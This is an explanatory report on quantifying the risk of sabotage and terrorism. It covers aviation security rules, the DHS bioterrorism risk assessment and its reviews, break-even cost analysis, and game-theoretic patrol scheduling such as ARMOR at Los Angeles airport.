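Aviation's failure calculation would work badly for sabotage because it relies on failures being independent. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. But a saboteur who finds a place where pipes from all three systems run close together can cut them all at once. The FAA guards against accidental versions of this problem by treating several failures as one unless the designer can show that they are independent.

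The FAA also does without probabilities for some accidents. It exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from the numerical limits because too many factors affect an evacuation, and it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so the manufacturer has to show that pilots would notice a warning and have time to act on it. Sabotage adds the further problem that attackers adapt to the defence.

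### Doors, bombs and scanners

After September 11, the FAA's *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002) required protection against intruders, small arms fire and fragmentation devices. According to Pilotfriend's *Security considerations*, which reproduces the 2002 text, the cockpit door must:

- withstand impacts of 300 joules at its critical points, roughly the energy of an 80-kilogram person running into it at 2.7 metres per second;
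- resist a steady pull of 250 pounds on the handle;
- stop bullets and fragments to level IIIa of a US body-armour standard.

In 2008 the FAA adopted a rule requiring manufacturers to protect the flight deck, cabin and cargo compartments from the effects of an explosive or incendiary device (Federal Register, 2008). Aircraft with more than 60 passenger seats or a maximum take-off weight above 100,000 pounds must also be designed with a "least risk bomb location", where the crew can put a suspicious object found during a flight, according to the copy of the rule at RisingUp.

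A later rule requires a secondary barrier for when a pilot has to open the cockpit door. It must delay anyone trying to rush in for at least five seconds, or for as long as a crew member needs to open and close the door if that is longer. The FAA (2024) also requires it to resist a load of 600 pounds towards the flight deck. As at a nuclear plant, the barrier only has to delay the attacker until someone can respond, here by shutting the door.

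These rules describe an attacker indirectly, through the force of a kick or the type of bullet that the cockpit door must withstand, and do not include a hijacking rate. The door's required strength is public, unlike the secret details of the nuclear DBT, but some information about bombs is restricted. The FAA (2008) refers airlines to government procedures for the least risk bomb location that are available only to people with a certified need to know.

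The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening in the United States, is more secretive when it certifies machines that scan bags for explosives. By law, a machine must detect the types, amounts and arrangements of explosive likely to cause catastrophic damage to an airliner. The government keeps the detailed list secret. A government laboratory tests how often a machine finds the listed explosives and how often it raises a false alarm. The detection rate is a conditional probability, like the P(E) of a nuclear site, because it is measured on bags that already contain explosives.

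Outside the United States, governments work to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Annex 17 to its founding convention requires each state to keep the threat to civil aviation under constant review and adjust its security programme on the basis of a risk assessment. Under ICAO's method, officials consider what attackers intend and are able to do, then grade the likelihood of a type of attack, its consequences and the weaknesses that current security measures leave. The grades run from low to high and help a state to set priorities, but ICAO sets no numerical target, such as one in a billion, that an airline could calculate and meet.

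### Cyber attacks on aircraft

Cyber security is harder to separate from system safety, because a hacker and an ordinary software fault could disable the same flight computer. The FAA began writing security conditions for individual designs with the Boeing 787. It issued 68 of these "special conditions" from 2013 to 2022.

In August 2024 the FAA proposed a general rule to replace most of them. *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) would require a manufacturer to protect an aircraft from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions" that could make it unsafe. The term includes malware but not jamming or physical attacks. It also excludes the theft of a credit card number, unless the thief's route into the payment device could also affect the safety of the flight.

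Under the proposal, the manufacturer would identify how an attacker could get in, assess how severe the effects would be and judge the "likelihood of exploitation". It would then add any protection needed for safety and tell airlines how to maintain it. The proposal sets no numerical limit on the likelihood of exploitation.

The methods come from industry standards, chiefly DO-326A, published by the US standards body RTCA and known in Europe as ED-202A. Engineers keep the severity scale from system safety but replace the probability of failure with a "level of threat", a graded judgement of how feasible a successful attack is. They consider how much skill and access an attacker would need and how well the protections would work. The more severe the effect of an attack, the lower its level of threat has to be.

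Suppose a passenger could reach the flight controls through the entertainment system. The effect would be catastrophic, so the design would have to achieve the lowest level of threat. The manufacturer could meet this requirement by removing the connection or adding several different protections, but not by arguing that few passengers are hackers.

Although the two scales look alike, "extremely low" on the threat scale does not mean one in a billion flight hours. A worn pump fails on one aircraft at a time, while a newly discovered software flaw may exist on every aircraft of a type. An attacker who publishes a working method could raise the threat to the whole fleet overnight, and an average over past flight hours would not predict the change. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that nobody has reported a successful cyber attack on avionics, the electronic systems that control an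 aircraft. It also warns that growing connections between aircraft and outside networks create more opportunities for attack.

The 2024 rule is still a proposal. Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported on June 1 that the FAA had not sent a final version to the White House budget office for approval. On the same day, the agency published another special condition, for a modified Boeing 757. The final rule did not appear in the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026) on September 15. In the meantime, the FAA reviews each manufacturer's risk assessment and test results and decides whether the protections are good enough. GAO found that this process follows the main federal and industry practices for reducing cyber risk.

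### The TSA's attempt to simulate terrorists

The TSA has tried to estimate the risk of attack directly. With Boeing, it developed the Risk Management Analysis Tool (RMAT), a computer model of terrorists attacking the US air transport system. The simulated terrorists had different resources, skills and preferences. They gathered information about the defences and chose among more than 60 types of attack. The model then estimated whether each layer of security would stop them, and calculated the deaths and economic losses if they got through. By running the model with and without a new scanner, for example, the TSA could estimate how much risk the scanner would remove.

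The simulated attackers could change their plans when the defences changed, which addressed the main objection to using past attack rates. The TSA asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to check whether the results were reliable. Morral, Price, Ortiz and colleagues (2012) published the evaluation as *Modeling Terrorism Risk to the Air Transportation System*.

They found that building RMAT had given the TSA a more sophisticated understanding of terrorism risk, but they did not think the agency should treat the model's results as credible estimates of that risk. The model needed thousands of inputs, including many about terrorists' preferences and abilities that neither experts nor scientific studies could supply with any precision. Even if the model had been logically sound, nobody could have known how large the errors in its results were.

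Analysts often handle uncertain inputs by varying them and rerunning the model. RAND doubted that RMAT suited this approach because it had so many uncertain inputs. Just 20 inputs, each set either high or low, give more than a million combinations.

The evaluation shows that RMAT, a detailed model of attackers, replaced the attack frequency with many narrower estimates. Nobody could estimate the attack frequency well, and most of the new numbers about the terrorists were no easier to estimate. The evaluation does not rule out simpler models of attackers.

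### How many attacks would justify the cost?

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer, avoid estimating the attack frequency. Their break-even analysis works backwards from the cost of a security measure to the number of attacks that would justify it:

attacks per year needed = annual cost ÷ (loss from a successful attack × share of the loss prevented)

The method counts only "otherwise successful" attacks, meaning those that would get past all the other layers of security. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) applied it to measures against another hijacking like those of September 11. Secondary cockpit barriers would cost $13.5 million a year across the US fleet and would be worth it if such an attack would otherwise succeed at least once in 200 years. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed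 officers on some flights, cost about $1.2 billion a year and would be worth it only if more than two attacks would otherwise succeed every year.

Dividing a measure's annual cost by the attack frequency at which it breaks even gives the average amount it saves per attack. This is $2.7 billion for the barriers and less than $600 million for the marshals, although the marshals cost almost 90 times as much a year. The barriers save more because they would be on every aircraft, while marshals are on only a small share of flights.

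Critics can challenge both numbers in the denominator. September 11 led to wars and years of lost business as well as deaths and destroyed buildings, and analysts disagree about how much of this to count in the loss. If the loss were ten times larger, the marshals would break even at about one attack every five years. The share of the loss that marshals prevent is also a judgement. If they deter hijackers from trying, there is no foiled attack to count, so their benefit may be larger than it looks.

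Displacement has the opposite effect. If half the hijackers who gave up on aircraft caused the same loss somewhere else, the measure would prevent only half as much harm, so it would take twice as many attacks to justify its cost.

These objections matter less when the break-even point is far from any believable attack rate. Most flights carry no marshal, so if hijackers were regularly mounting attacks that only a marshal could stop, some would have succeeded since 2001. Defenders of the marshal programme must therefore rely mainly on deterrence, or on a much larger estimate of the loss. The barriers are easier to justify, because their break-even rate is only one attack in 200 years and the United States suffered four hijackings on a single morning in 2001.

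The method is less helpful when the break-even rate is neither clearly above nor clearly below the true rate. Stewart and Mueller found that a programme to train and arm airline pilots would break even if the chance of an attack that would otherwise succeed were 2 percent each year, or about one attack in 50 years. Reasonable people could put the true rate on either side of that figure, so officials deciding whether to fund the programme would still have to judge which side was more likely.

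## What happened when the US government put probabilities on terrorist attacks?

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimated the probabilities of biological attacks on the United States. A committee of scientists that DHS had asked to review the work concluded that nobody should base decisions on it. DHS disputed the committee's main reasons and kept the basic method. In 2010 a second committee found that none of the department's methods for terrorism risk was ready to support decisions, although its methods for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were.

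### How the 2006 assessment worked

A presidential directive of April 2004 told DHS to assess biological threats every two years. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, to produce the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk so that officials could decide which countermeasures to fund (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*). All five authors had served on the review committee.

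DHS based its method on accident analysis for nuclear reactors. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the 2008 review, describes an event tree with 17 stages. Twelve stages covered the attackers' choices, such as what to attack, and five covered the authorities' chances to detect or stop them. The probability of each branch could depend on earlier branches. In theory, the tree had about a billion paths.

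Unlike a design basis threat, the assessment included an attack frequency. Its first stage was the rate at which terrorists would attempt attacks, which could take four values.

For each branch of the tree, a group of experts agreed on an expected value for the probability and reportedly gave some indication of the range around it. Analysts turned these answers into a spread of possible probabilities. There were thousands of branch probabilities to estimate, because a choice late in the tree might have a different probability for each combination of earlier choices. Accounts differ on who the experts were. The committee found that most came from Battelle, while DHS emphasised the role of intelligence analysts.

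A computer analysed each agent as if terrorists had already chosen it. It drew 500 sets of probabilities from the experts' ranges, solved the tree for each set and combined the results with separate estimates of how many people would die. Analysts then weighted each agent's results by the probability that terrorists would choose it.

A much smaller tree, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. Suppose terrorists attempt an attack once every ten years. They choose method A with a probability of 0.7 and method B with a probability of 0.3. The authorities stop 60 percent of attempts with A and 20 percent with B. A successful attack using A kills 100 people, and one using B kills 1,000.

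| Method | Calculation | Expected deaths per year | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 | 2.8 | 10% |
| B | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 1,000 | 24 | 90% |

DHS reported only the equivalent of the last column. It normalised the risks, dividing each agent's risk by the total for all agents. In the small example, the shares would be the same if terrorists attempted an attack once a century, because the attack frequency multiplies both rows equally.

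### The reviewers change their verdict

DHS asked the National Research Council, then the research arm of the National Academies, to review the method. The review committee's 2007 interim report was fairly favourable. According to DHS (2008), which quoted the interim report in a written reply to a draft of the final one, the committee called the method "adequate but incomplete" and found it mostly consistent with accepted practice in other fields. The committee also asked for a clear statement of the assessment's purpose, a better analysis of intelligent adversaries and more attention to reducing risk.

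The final report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was far harsher. Its subtitle was "A Call for Change", and the committee advised that the assessment "should not be used as a basis for decision making" until DHS had corrected its faults. The main recommendations were to:

- model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and pursue their own goals;
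- ask experts for single probabilities instead of ranges;
- stop normalising the results;
- remove the stages for attack frequency and repeated attacks, and merge other stages where possible;
- simplify the model of how disease spreads;
- count economic, environmental and agricultural losses as well as deaths and illness.

The committee explained that it had seen the full 2006 assessment only after issuing its interim report. DHS answered that, according to its security records, copies went to the chairman, another member and the Academies' headquarters in October 2006, months before the interim report. It also pointed out that the committee had known how the assessment treated terrorists' choices since its first meeting. This is a fair complaint about how the committee explained its change of mind, but it doesn't help determine which of the two verdicts was right.

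### Fixed probabilities for people who choose

The committee's most important objection was that experts had to say in advance how likely terrorists were to make each choice. It thought these probabilities should come from analyzing the attackers' goals and options. Because the experts' estimates were set in advance, a discovery that an agent was far more or less deadly than believed would change the estimated consequences but not the estimated probability that terrorists would choose it.

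Parnell and colleagues used the September 11 attacks to illustrate the danger. Experts would have assigned small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using aircraft as weapons. Analysts would have multiplied these by the number of deaths and dismissed the risk as insignificant.

The illustration is weaker than it looks. Even though a scenario with ten steps, each with a probability of one in ten, has a probability of only one in ten billion, analysts add up the risks from all the scenarios, and many small risks can make a large one. The method fails if the experts give too little weight to the few scenarios that would appeal most to an attacker.

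DHS replied that its experts had thought about terrorists' aims and reasoning before giving their probabilities. It said that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a February 2007 meeting that an analyst could do this. The committee answered that an expert would have to understand the attackers' whole decision, with all its options and outcomes, to give a sound probability for any part of it. It saw no evidence that the experts had done so. Even if they had, their probabilities would have been out of date as soon as the government improved a defence and terrorists noticed.

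The committee wanted DHS analysts to assume hypothetical attackers who make the best choices they can against known defences. This would give a cautious estimate of risk without requiring DHS to predict attacks. It suggested three kinds of model for this, including a "bioterrorism decision model" by its chairman, Gregory Parnell.

DHS called this worst-case planning. It argued that biological attacks involve many complicated steps, and that terrorists would not know which choices would do the most harm when even the government's own models could not always predict it. Analysts would need to know what terrorists believed about the consequences, and DHS said no such data existed. This is a reasonable objection to assuming perfect attackers. But DHS's own experts also had to guess what terrorists believed when they judged which options terrorists would choose, and this guess was harder to see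 because it was combined with their other judgments in a single probability.

DHS also had a simpler analysis, which scored the agents against several criteria and confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the event tree's priorities. DHS complained that the committee had barely mentioned this check. The agreement makes a gross error in the calculations less likely. It is weaker evidence that the judgements about terrorists were right, because both analyses came from the same project and may have relied on similar ones.

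### A ranking without a scale

The committee objected to normalisation because it hid the size of the risk. Suppose three agents have expected losses of 60, 30 and 10 deaths a year, and a new detection system cuts each to a third, or 20, 10 and 3.3. The shares remain 60, 30 and 10 percent, so a reader of the normalised results would see no benefit.

DHS replied that its customers wanted relative risk. An official from the White House Homeland Security Council had told the committee that he was satisfied with the rankings. DHS added that it could remove the normalisation at the "push of a button". A ranking may be enough for an official dividing a fixed vaccine budget among diseases, but one deciding the size of the budget needs to know the total risk.

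Normalisation also affected the argument over mathematical mistakes. The 2006 assessment contained a wrong formula for the number of attacks terrorists would carry out before the authorities stopped them. If the first attack succeeds and each further one has a probability p of succeeding, the expected total is

1 ÷ (1 − p)

With p at 0.9, terrorists would carry out ten attacks on average, but the assessment's formula gave 1.25 and Battelle's proposed correction gave 91. DHS described the original mistake as typographical and said it did not affect the results, because the number of attacks multiplied every agent's risk equally and cancelled out. It cancels only when the risks are normalised, and DHS estimated that the error would have changed absolute risks by a factor of one half.

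DHS had a better answer to another alleged mistake. The committee believed that the computer drew the probabilities for a stage's branches one at a time and set the last to whatever made the total 1, ignoring the experts' range for that branch. It wanted a joint distribution, which covers all the branches together and reflects how they depend on one another. DHS said its method already provided one, because it had turned each choice among several options into a series of two-way choices. With three options, for instance, the computer might draw 0.5 for the first and then give the second 60 percent of the remainder, making the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1. If the software worked this way, the committee had misunderstood it. Outsiders could not check because the full assessment was classified, and DHS noted that the Academies' peer reviewers had not been able to read it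 either.

The committee and DHS also disagreed about whether to ask experts for ranges. Suppose an expert thinks the probability of an event that would kill 1,000 people is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The expected loss is 200 deaths, the same as if the expert had answered 0.2. The committee concluded that the ranges added work without changing the overall distribution of consequences. DHS answered that without the ranges, officials would have treated the ranking as certain. The committee was right about the arithmetic, but DHS had a good reason to keep the ranges, since officials should know when two agents are too close to rank.

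DHS said the committee had reviewed the wrong disease model. The committee had criticised plans for the 2008 assessment, but the 2006 version had used that type of model for only six of the 28 agents. DHS regarded the call to include economic and environmental losses as a question of scope and had already added them to the 2008 version. Parnell and colleagues maintained that none of the 2008 changes would have altered the committee's assessment of the method.

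The recommendation to remove the attack frequency received less attention. The committee doubted that any constant rate would remain valid after an actual attack. The government had changed its defences so much after September 11 that the committee believed any detected attack, even a failed one, would change every probability in the tree. Analysts would have to re-estimate the important ones from scratch, and the attack frequency would be unreliable when officials most wanted to consult it.

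### Why only the natural-disaster models passed

In the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2008, Congress had separately asked for a review of risk analysis across the whole department. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) examined six models and processes, including the bioterrorism assessment. It found that only the methods for natural disasters were adequate to support decisions, because DHS had not tested whether the others were valid and reliable.

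The models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes used extensive data, and analysts had checked them against real events, but the terrorism models had no comparable test. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey was satisfied with a model it had started to develop for its own facilities, but the committee thought it was needlessly complex and wanted outside experts to examine it. The formulas for distributing security grants relied mainly on population. The committee found the grant programmes reasonably run, given the political constraints, but told DHS to be open about what it was measuring.

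DHS said it was acting on most of the 2008 recommendations about bioterrorism. The 2010 committee called the response incremental and thought much deeper change was needed. The model still required more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of biological terrorism could support.

The committee also advised DHS not to combine terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk. It preferred to present the results side by side, with their different units and degrees of uncertainty. Officials could still use one model to compare two projects that each reduced several kinds of risk.

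Some natural disasters are almost as hard to analyse as terrorism. The National Research Council gave the example of an earthquake that breaches the levees of the Sacramento–San Joaquin delta and lets in salt water, which could interrupt a major water supply to Los Angeles for nine months. Such a disaster has never happened, so analysts have no adequate record to work from.

The committee suggested that terrorism analysts might learn from earthquake planning. Scientists cannot predict when an earthquake will strike, so governments concentrate on strengthening buildings and preparing for recovery. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Defense Department, had gone further in 2009, arguing that nobody can validate a model that predicts rare events that have never occurred. It recommended working on smaller parts of the problem that people can test. Mock attacks on nuclear plants are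 one such test.

### When multiplication gives the wrong ranking

DHS divided terrorism risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Analysts often multiply the three:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

This formula is Sandia's security equation with different terms. Threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds. The National Research Council agreed that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, but rejected multiplying them. Attackers look for places where vulnerability and consequence are high, so a change in either one also changes the threat. Analysts therefore cannot estimate the three separately and then multiply them.

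The committee cited 2008 work by the risk analyst Cox on the limits of treating the formula's three terms as independent. Cox argued that the formula can rank risks in the wrong order. This can happen even when the threat is the same everywhere, as an invented example shows.

Site A is busy half the time and quiet the other half, and it has far more guards when it is busy. Site B is always the same.

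| Site | Chance that an attack succeeds | Loss if it succeeds | Expected loss per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, busy | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A, quiet | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| B | 0.4 | 400 | 160 |

A's expected loss is 95 if attacks come at random times and 100 if attackers choose the best moment, so B is the greater risk either way. But an analyst who uses averages multiplies A's vulnerability of 0.5 by its consequence of 550 and gets 275, which makes A seem much more dangerous than B. Money spent on A because of that ranking would go to the wrong site.

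Now suppose A's managers make the opposite mistake and leave the site almost unguarded when it is busy. An attack then has a 0.9 chance of success when the loss would be 1,000 and a 0.1 chance when it would be 100. The averages have not changed, so the formula still gives 275. But the expected loss is 455 if the attack comes at a random time and 900 if the attackers wait until the site is busy.

An analyst could fix this example by treating the busy and quiet periods as separate scenarios, as a good event tree would, so the formula's defenders can blame careless averaging. But estimating the threat would still require the probability that attackers will choose each period, which depends on how much they know about the guards.

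Specialists continued to disagree. DHS had asked two of them, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to survey the literature and poll leading experts for its reply to the committee. DHS summarized their findings as showing that using event trees and expert probabilities for terrorists' decisions was reasonable at best and open to scientific debate at worst. Ezell and several colleagues defended probabilistic methods again in 2010. Gerald Brown, who had served on the 2008 committee, and Cox argued in 2011 that such methods can mislead, partly because attackers may know things that the experts do not.

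Suppose experts know that exactly one of ten possible attack plans would work but cannot tell which. Given what they know, they correctly give each plan a 10 percent chance of success. But attackers who investigate all ten and find the right one will succeed every time, so a defence designed around the 10 percent estimate would be far too weak.

The National Research Council's 2010 committee considered the debate unsettled. It noted that some analysts thought probabilities were reasonable when the attack scenario was narrow enough, while others wanted to replace them with game theory. It also acknowledged that nobody had yet developed full game-theoretic methods for problems of realistic complexity. It advised DHS to explore alternatives to fixed probabilities, including estimates that change as new information about terrorists arrives.

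### Probabilities that depend on one another

DHS promised in 2008 to include "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in its later assessments, but reserved the right to decide which ones qualified. For the 2008 assessment, it kept the event tree and still reported relative risk, using an improved calculation that Pollock had helped develop.

The National Academies have since returned to the subject for the Department of Defense in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The committee warned that different routes to disaster can interact. For instance, an accident may also mislead a government about what is happening. Analysts will underestimate the risk unless they allow for such interactions and include every class of scenario they can think of.

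*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second part of the National Academies' study, describes how to calculate a scenario's probability from conditional probabilities, each of which accounts for the events before it. This avoids treating connected events as independent. Analysts can also use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to allow for false alarms and missed warnings.

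Suppose analysts believe that the chance of a plot against a particular site this year is one in 1,000. A warning sign appears in 90 percent of years with a plot and in 2 percent of years without one. (The numbers are invented.) If the sign appears, the revised probability is

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.043

The warning raises the estimate from 0.1 percent to about 4 percent, which might justify extra patrols even though the warning is probably false. If the analysts had started with 0.01 percent, the same warning would have raised the estimate to only about 0.4 percent. They can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to move from their first estimate, but they still have to choose that estimate, and they have very little to base it on for an attack that has never happened.

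## Can the attacker's choices be modelled instead?

Analysts can model which target an attacker would choose if they make assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows. The model then calculates the choice instead of taking it from an expert's guess, and the result changes when the defence changes. Police forces have used this approach to plan patrols. But the models do not predict how many attackers there will be in a year.

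### One guard and two targets

A Stackelberg security game has two players, a defender and an attacker, who each receive a payoff that depends on both the defence and the attack. The defender moves first by committing to a strategy, usually a set of probabilities for where the guards will be. The attacker observes those probabilities, but not where the guards are that day, and then picks a target.

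In an invented example, one guard can cover one of two targets. The first is worth 100 to the attacker and the second 80, and an attack on a covered target gains nothing. Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. If the guard covers the first target with probability g, the attacker can expect

first target: 100 × (1 − g)

second target: 80 × g

The second formula contains g because the second target is open whenever the guard is at the first.

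| Chance that the guard is at the first target | Expected gain, first target | Expected gain, second target | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 5/9 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

The defender does best by making the attacker's gains from the two targets equal. Setting 100 × (1 − g) = 80 × g gives g = 100/180, or 5/9, and the attacker then gains about 44.4 at either target. If the defender spends more time than this at the first target, the attacker can gain more by going to the second, and if the defender spends less, the attacker can gain more at the first.

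The analyst specified the values of the two targets but not the probability of an attack on either. The attacker's choice followed from those values and the guard's schedule. In the earlier example of attackers switching between two sites, the annual loss could fall anywhere in a wide range because nothing determined where the attackers would go. A game determines this by assuming that they go where they gain most.

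The schedule has to be random. A guard who spent five days at the first target and then four at the second would keep the right proportions, but an attacker who learned the rotation could strike the first target on the sixth day and gain 100.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes the standard solution, called a Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium. The defender chooses the best random strategy, assuming the attacker will observe it and respond as well as possible. The equilibrium is called "strong" because the analyst assumes that an attacker who finds two targets equally attractive picks the one that is better for the defender. This assumption doesn't affect the result at the 5/9 tie, because the defender loses 44.4 either way.

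Moving first can help a defender when one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a small game in which the leader gets a payoff of 2 if both players move at once. If the leader instead commits to choosing each of two actions half the time, the follower responds differently and the leader gets 3.5.

### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

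Pita and colleagues built ARMOR, a program that schedules police at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport police began using it in August 2007 to decide which inbound roads should have checkpoints, and that November they began using it to schedule dog patrols in the terminals as well.

In the checkpoint game, the police choose which roads to put checkpoints on, and an attacker chooses one road or decides not to attack. The payoffs depend on the damage an attack using that road could do, the attacker's abilities and the chance that a checkpoint would catch him, which falls when traffic is heavy. An attacker who is caught may still gain something from the publicity, so the two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites.

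The police do not know what kind of attacker they face. They might assume a 20 percent chance of a well-financed terrorist and an 80 percent chance of an amateur. For any schedule, the program works out each type's best response. It then looks for the schedule with the highest value of

sum over attacker types of (probability of the type × police's expected reward against that type's best response)

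If there are three possible checkpoints, A, B and C, and enough officers for two, the program might assign them to A and B 70 percent of the time, A and C 15 percent, and B and C 15 percent. It draws one pair at random for each time slot. Officers can override the draw if they have specific intelligence, but the program warns them when an override departs sharply from the calculated probabilities.

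*Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) notes that such games are manageable to solve with one fully known attacker but hard with several possible types. The largest dog-patrol game at the airport had 784 possible police actions against eight terminals. ARMOR's method solved it for four types of attacker within 80 seconds, while an older method could not get beyond two types in 20 minutes.

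Other agencies later adopted related programs. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), the Federal Air Marshal Service has used IRIS since 2009 to decide which flights carry marshals. The Coast Guard uses PROTECT to schedule patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

### Does it work outside the model?

In a simulation, three dog units on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six units that were equally likely to be at any terminal. On one Friday, the police's expected reward was 1.37 with three units and −1.47 with six.

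This comparison used the same assumed attacker that ARMOR had used to choose its schedule. Because ARMOR's schedule was the best one against that attacker, it was guaranteed to do at least as well as any other schedule with the same number of units. The size of its advantage is informative only if real attackers resemble the assumed one.

Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, sort the evidence for ARMOR by how it was obtained. Several of them had worked on the program. They report simulations and laboratory experiments in which volunteers played attackers trying to steal treasure guarded by pirates, and earned more money if they did well. ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones whether players saw all, part or none of the pirates' strategy. The result is more persuasive than a simulation because the players were people who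 did not always choose the best option, though they were not terrorists planning an attack.

The field evidence is much thinner. In January 2009, police at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, including 22 guns in one stop, and made five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call these data encouraging but not conclusive. Even "encouraging" is generous, because they give no count from before ARMOR for comparison, and a person with a gun near an airport may have no plan to attack it. Other things had also changed at the airport, which used to run one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order and now had the budget for several.

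Police commanders praised ARMOR, and a team of Israeli transport security experts judged it a key part of the airport's defences. Officers rarely changed its schedules. This shows that the program was practical and had no obvious flaw. The police most wanted it to deter attacks, but nobody can count the attacks that did not happen.

*Human-Agent Decision-making* describes field evaluation as having been a major open challenge until researchers ran a large trial of TRUSTS, a program that schedules ticket inspections on public transport. Fare dodgers are common enough to count, but terrorist attacks are so rare that a similar trial would be difficult, for the same reason that their frequency is hard to estimate.

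### Spending on every target at once

A government can also spend money on measures that aren't specific to one target. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, starts with independent sites, where guarding one does not protect the others. He then adds border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect all the sites if they succeed.

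In the two-target example, suppose better border control stops a quarter of attackers before they reach either target. The attacker's best result falls from 44.4 to 33.3, and he cannot avoid the loss by switching targets.

Powell also considers threats that are only partly strategic. Public health spending, for example, pays for hospitals and laboratories that deal with both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. Natural outbreaks do not respond to the defence, so they still need an ordinary estimate of frequency.

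### Adversarial risk analysis

In a standard game, each player knows the other's payoffs, and each knows that the other knows. This is a strange assumption about terrorists, who hide their aims. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) introduced adversarial risk analysis (ARA) as an alternative. An analyst using ARA advises only the defender and treats everything the defender does not know about the attacker as uncertain.

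Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, apply the method to an illustrative decision about putting undercover marshals on all US flights. It works like this:

1. The analyst writes down the attacker's decision as the attacker would see it. Terrorists try to hijack a plane if the chance of success and the value of success make it better than not trying.
2. The analyst does not know those numbers, so each one gets a range with probabilities attached.
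3. A computer draws one value from each range, works out the terrorists' best choice and records it.
4. After 10,000 draws, the share in which the terrorists try to hijack a plane becomes the defender's probability of an attack.

Rios and Rios Insua assumed two classes of terrorist. The first tried to hijack a plane in 84 percent of draws and the second in 39 percent. The defender thought the first class four times as likely as the second, so the overall probability was

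0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75

With that probability, the defender's expected value was 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them. Given the payoffs in the example, marshals are the better choice if the probability of an attack is above about 0.31. The estimate of 0.75 could therefore be much too high without changing the decision.

The marshals are undercover, so the terrorists have to guess whether they are on board. The analyst must estimate that guess, which depends on what the terrorists think the defender thinks about them, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua add levels of this reasoning until the defender has no more information to add, then use a deliberately uninformative distribution and check whether the advice depends on it. If it does, the defender needs more intelligence. Banks, Gallego and colleagues say in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that people rarely reason beyond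 the second level, except in highly structured games such as chess.

When attackers can see the defence, the analyst calculates a separate probability for each defence. In the example of the guard and the two targets, suppose the defender is unsure how much the attacker values the first target, and any value from 60 to 140 is equally likely. The second target is still worth 80 to the attacker, and the defender's losses remain 100 and 80.

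| Chance that the guard is at the first target | Attacker prefers the first if he values it above | Probability that he attacks the first | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 75% | 47.5 |
| 5/9 | 100 | 50% | 44.4 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 25% | 46.0 |

Reallocating a tenth of the guard's time cuts the probability of an attack on the first target from 75 to 25 percent. Experts had to fix such probabilities in advance for the government's bioterrorism event trees. With adversarial risk analysis (ARA), they instead estimate the attacker's values and beliefs, which are used to calculate probabilities that change with the defence.

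### When a defence gives away a secret

Attackers can also infer from visible spending where a defender feels weak. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) studies the resulting dilemma. Extra guards make a vulnerable site safer, but they may also show attackers that it is vulnerable.

Rios and Rios Insua work through a case in which the defender uses this to mislead an attacker. Two sites each start with half the defensive resources, and an attack on either site fails with a probability equal to that site's share. The attacker sees any transfer between the sites but does not know the starting shares. The defender believes the attacker overestimates the first site's share.

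Their simulation recommends moving 15 percent of all the resources from the first site to the second. The defender then expects the attacker to strike the second site with a probability of 0.94, because the move strengthens his impression that the first was well defended. The chance that the defence holds is

0.06 × 0.35 + 0.94 × 0.65 ≈ 0.63

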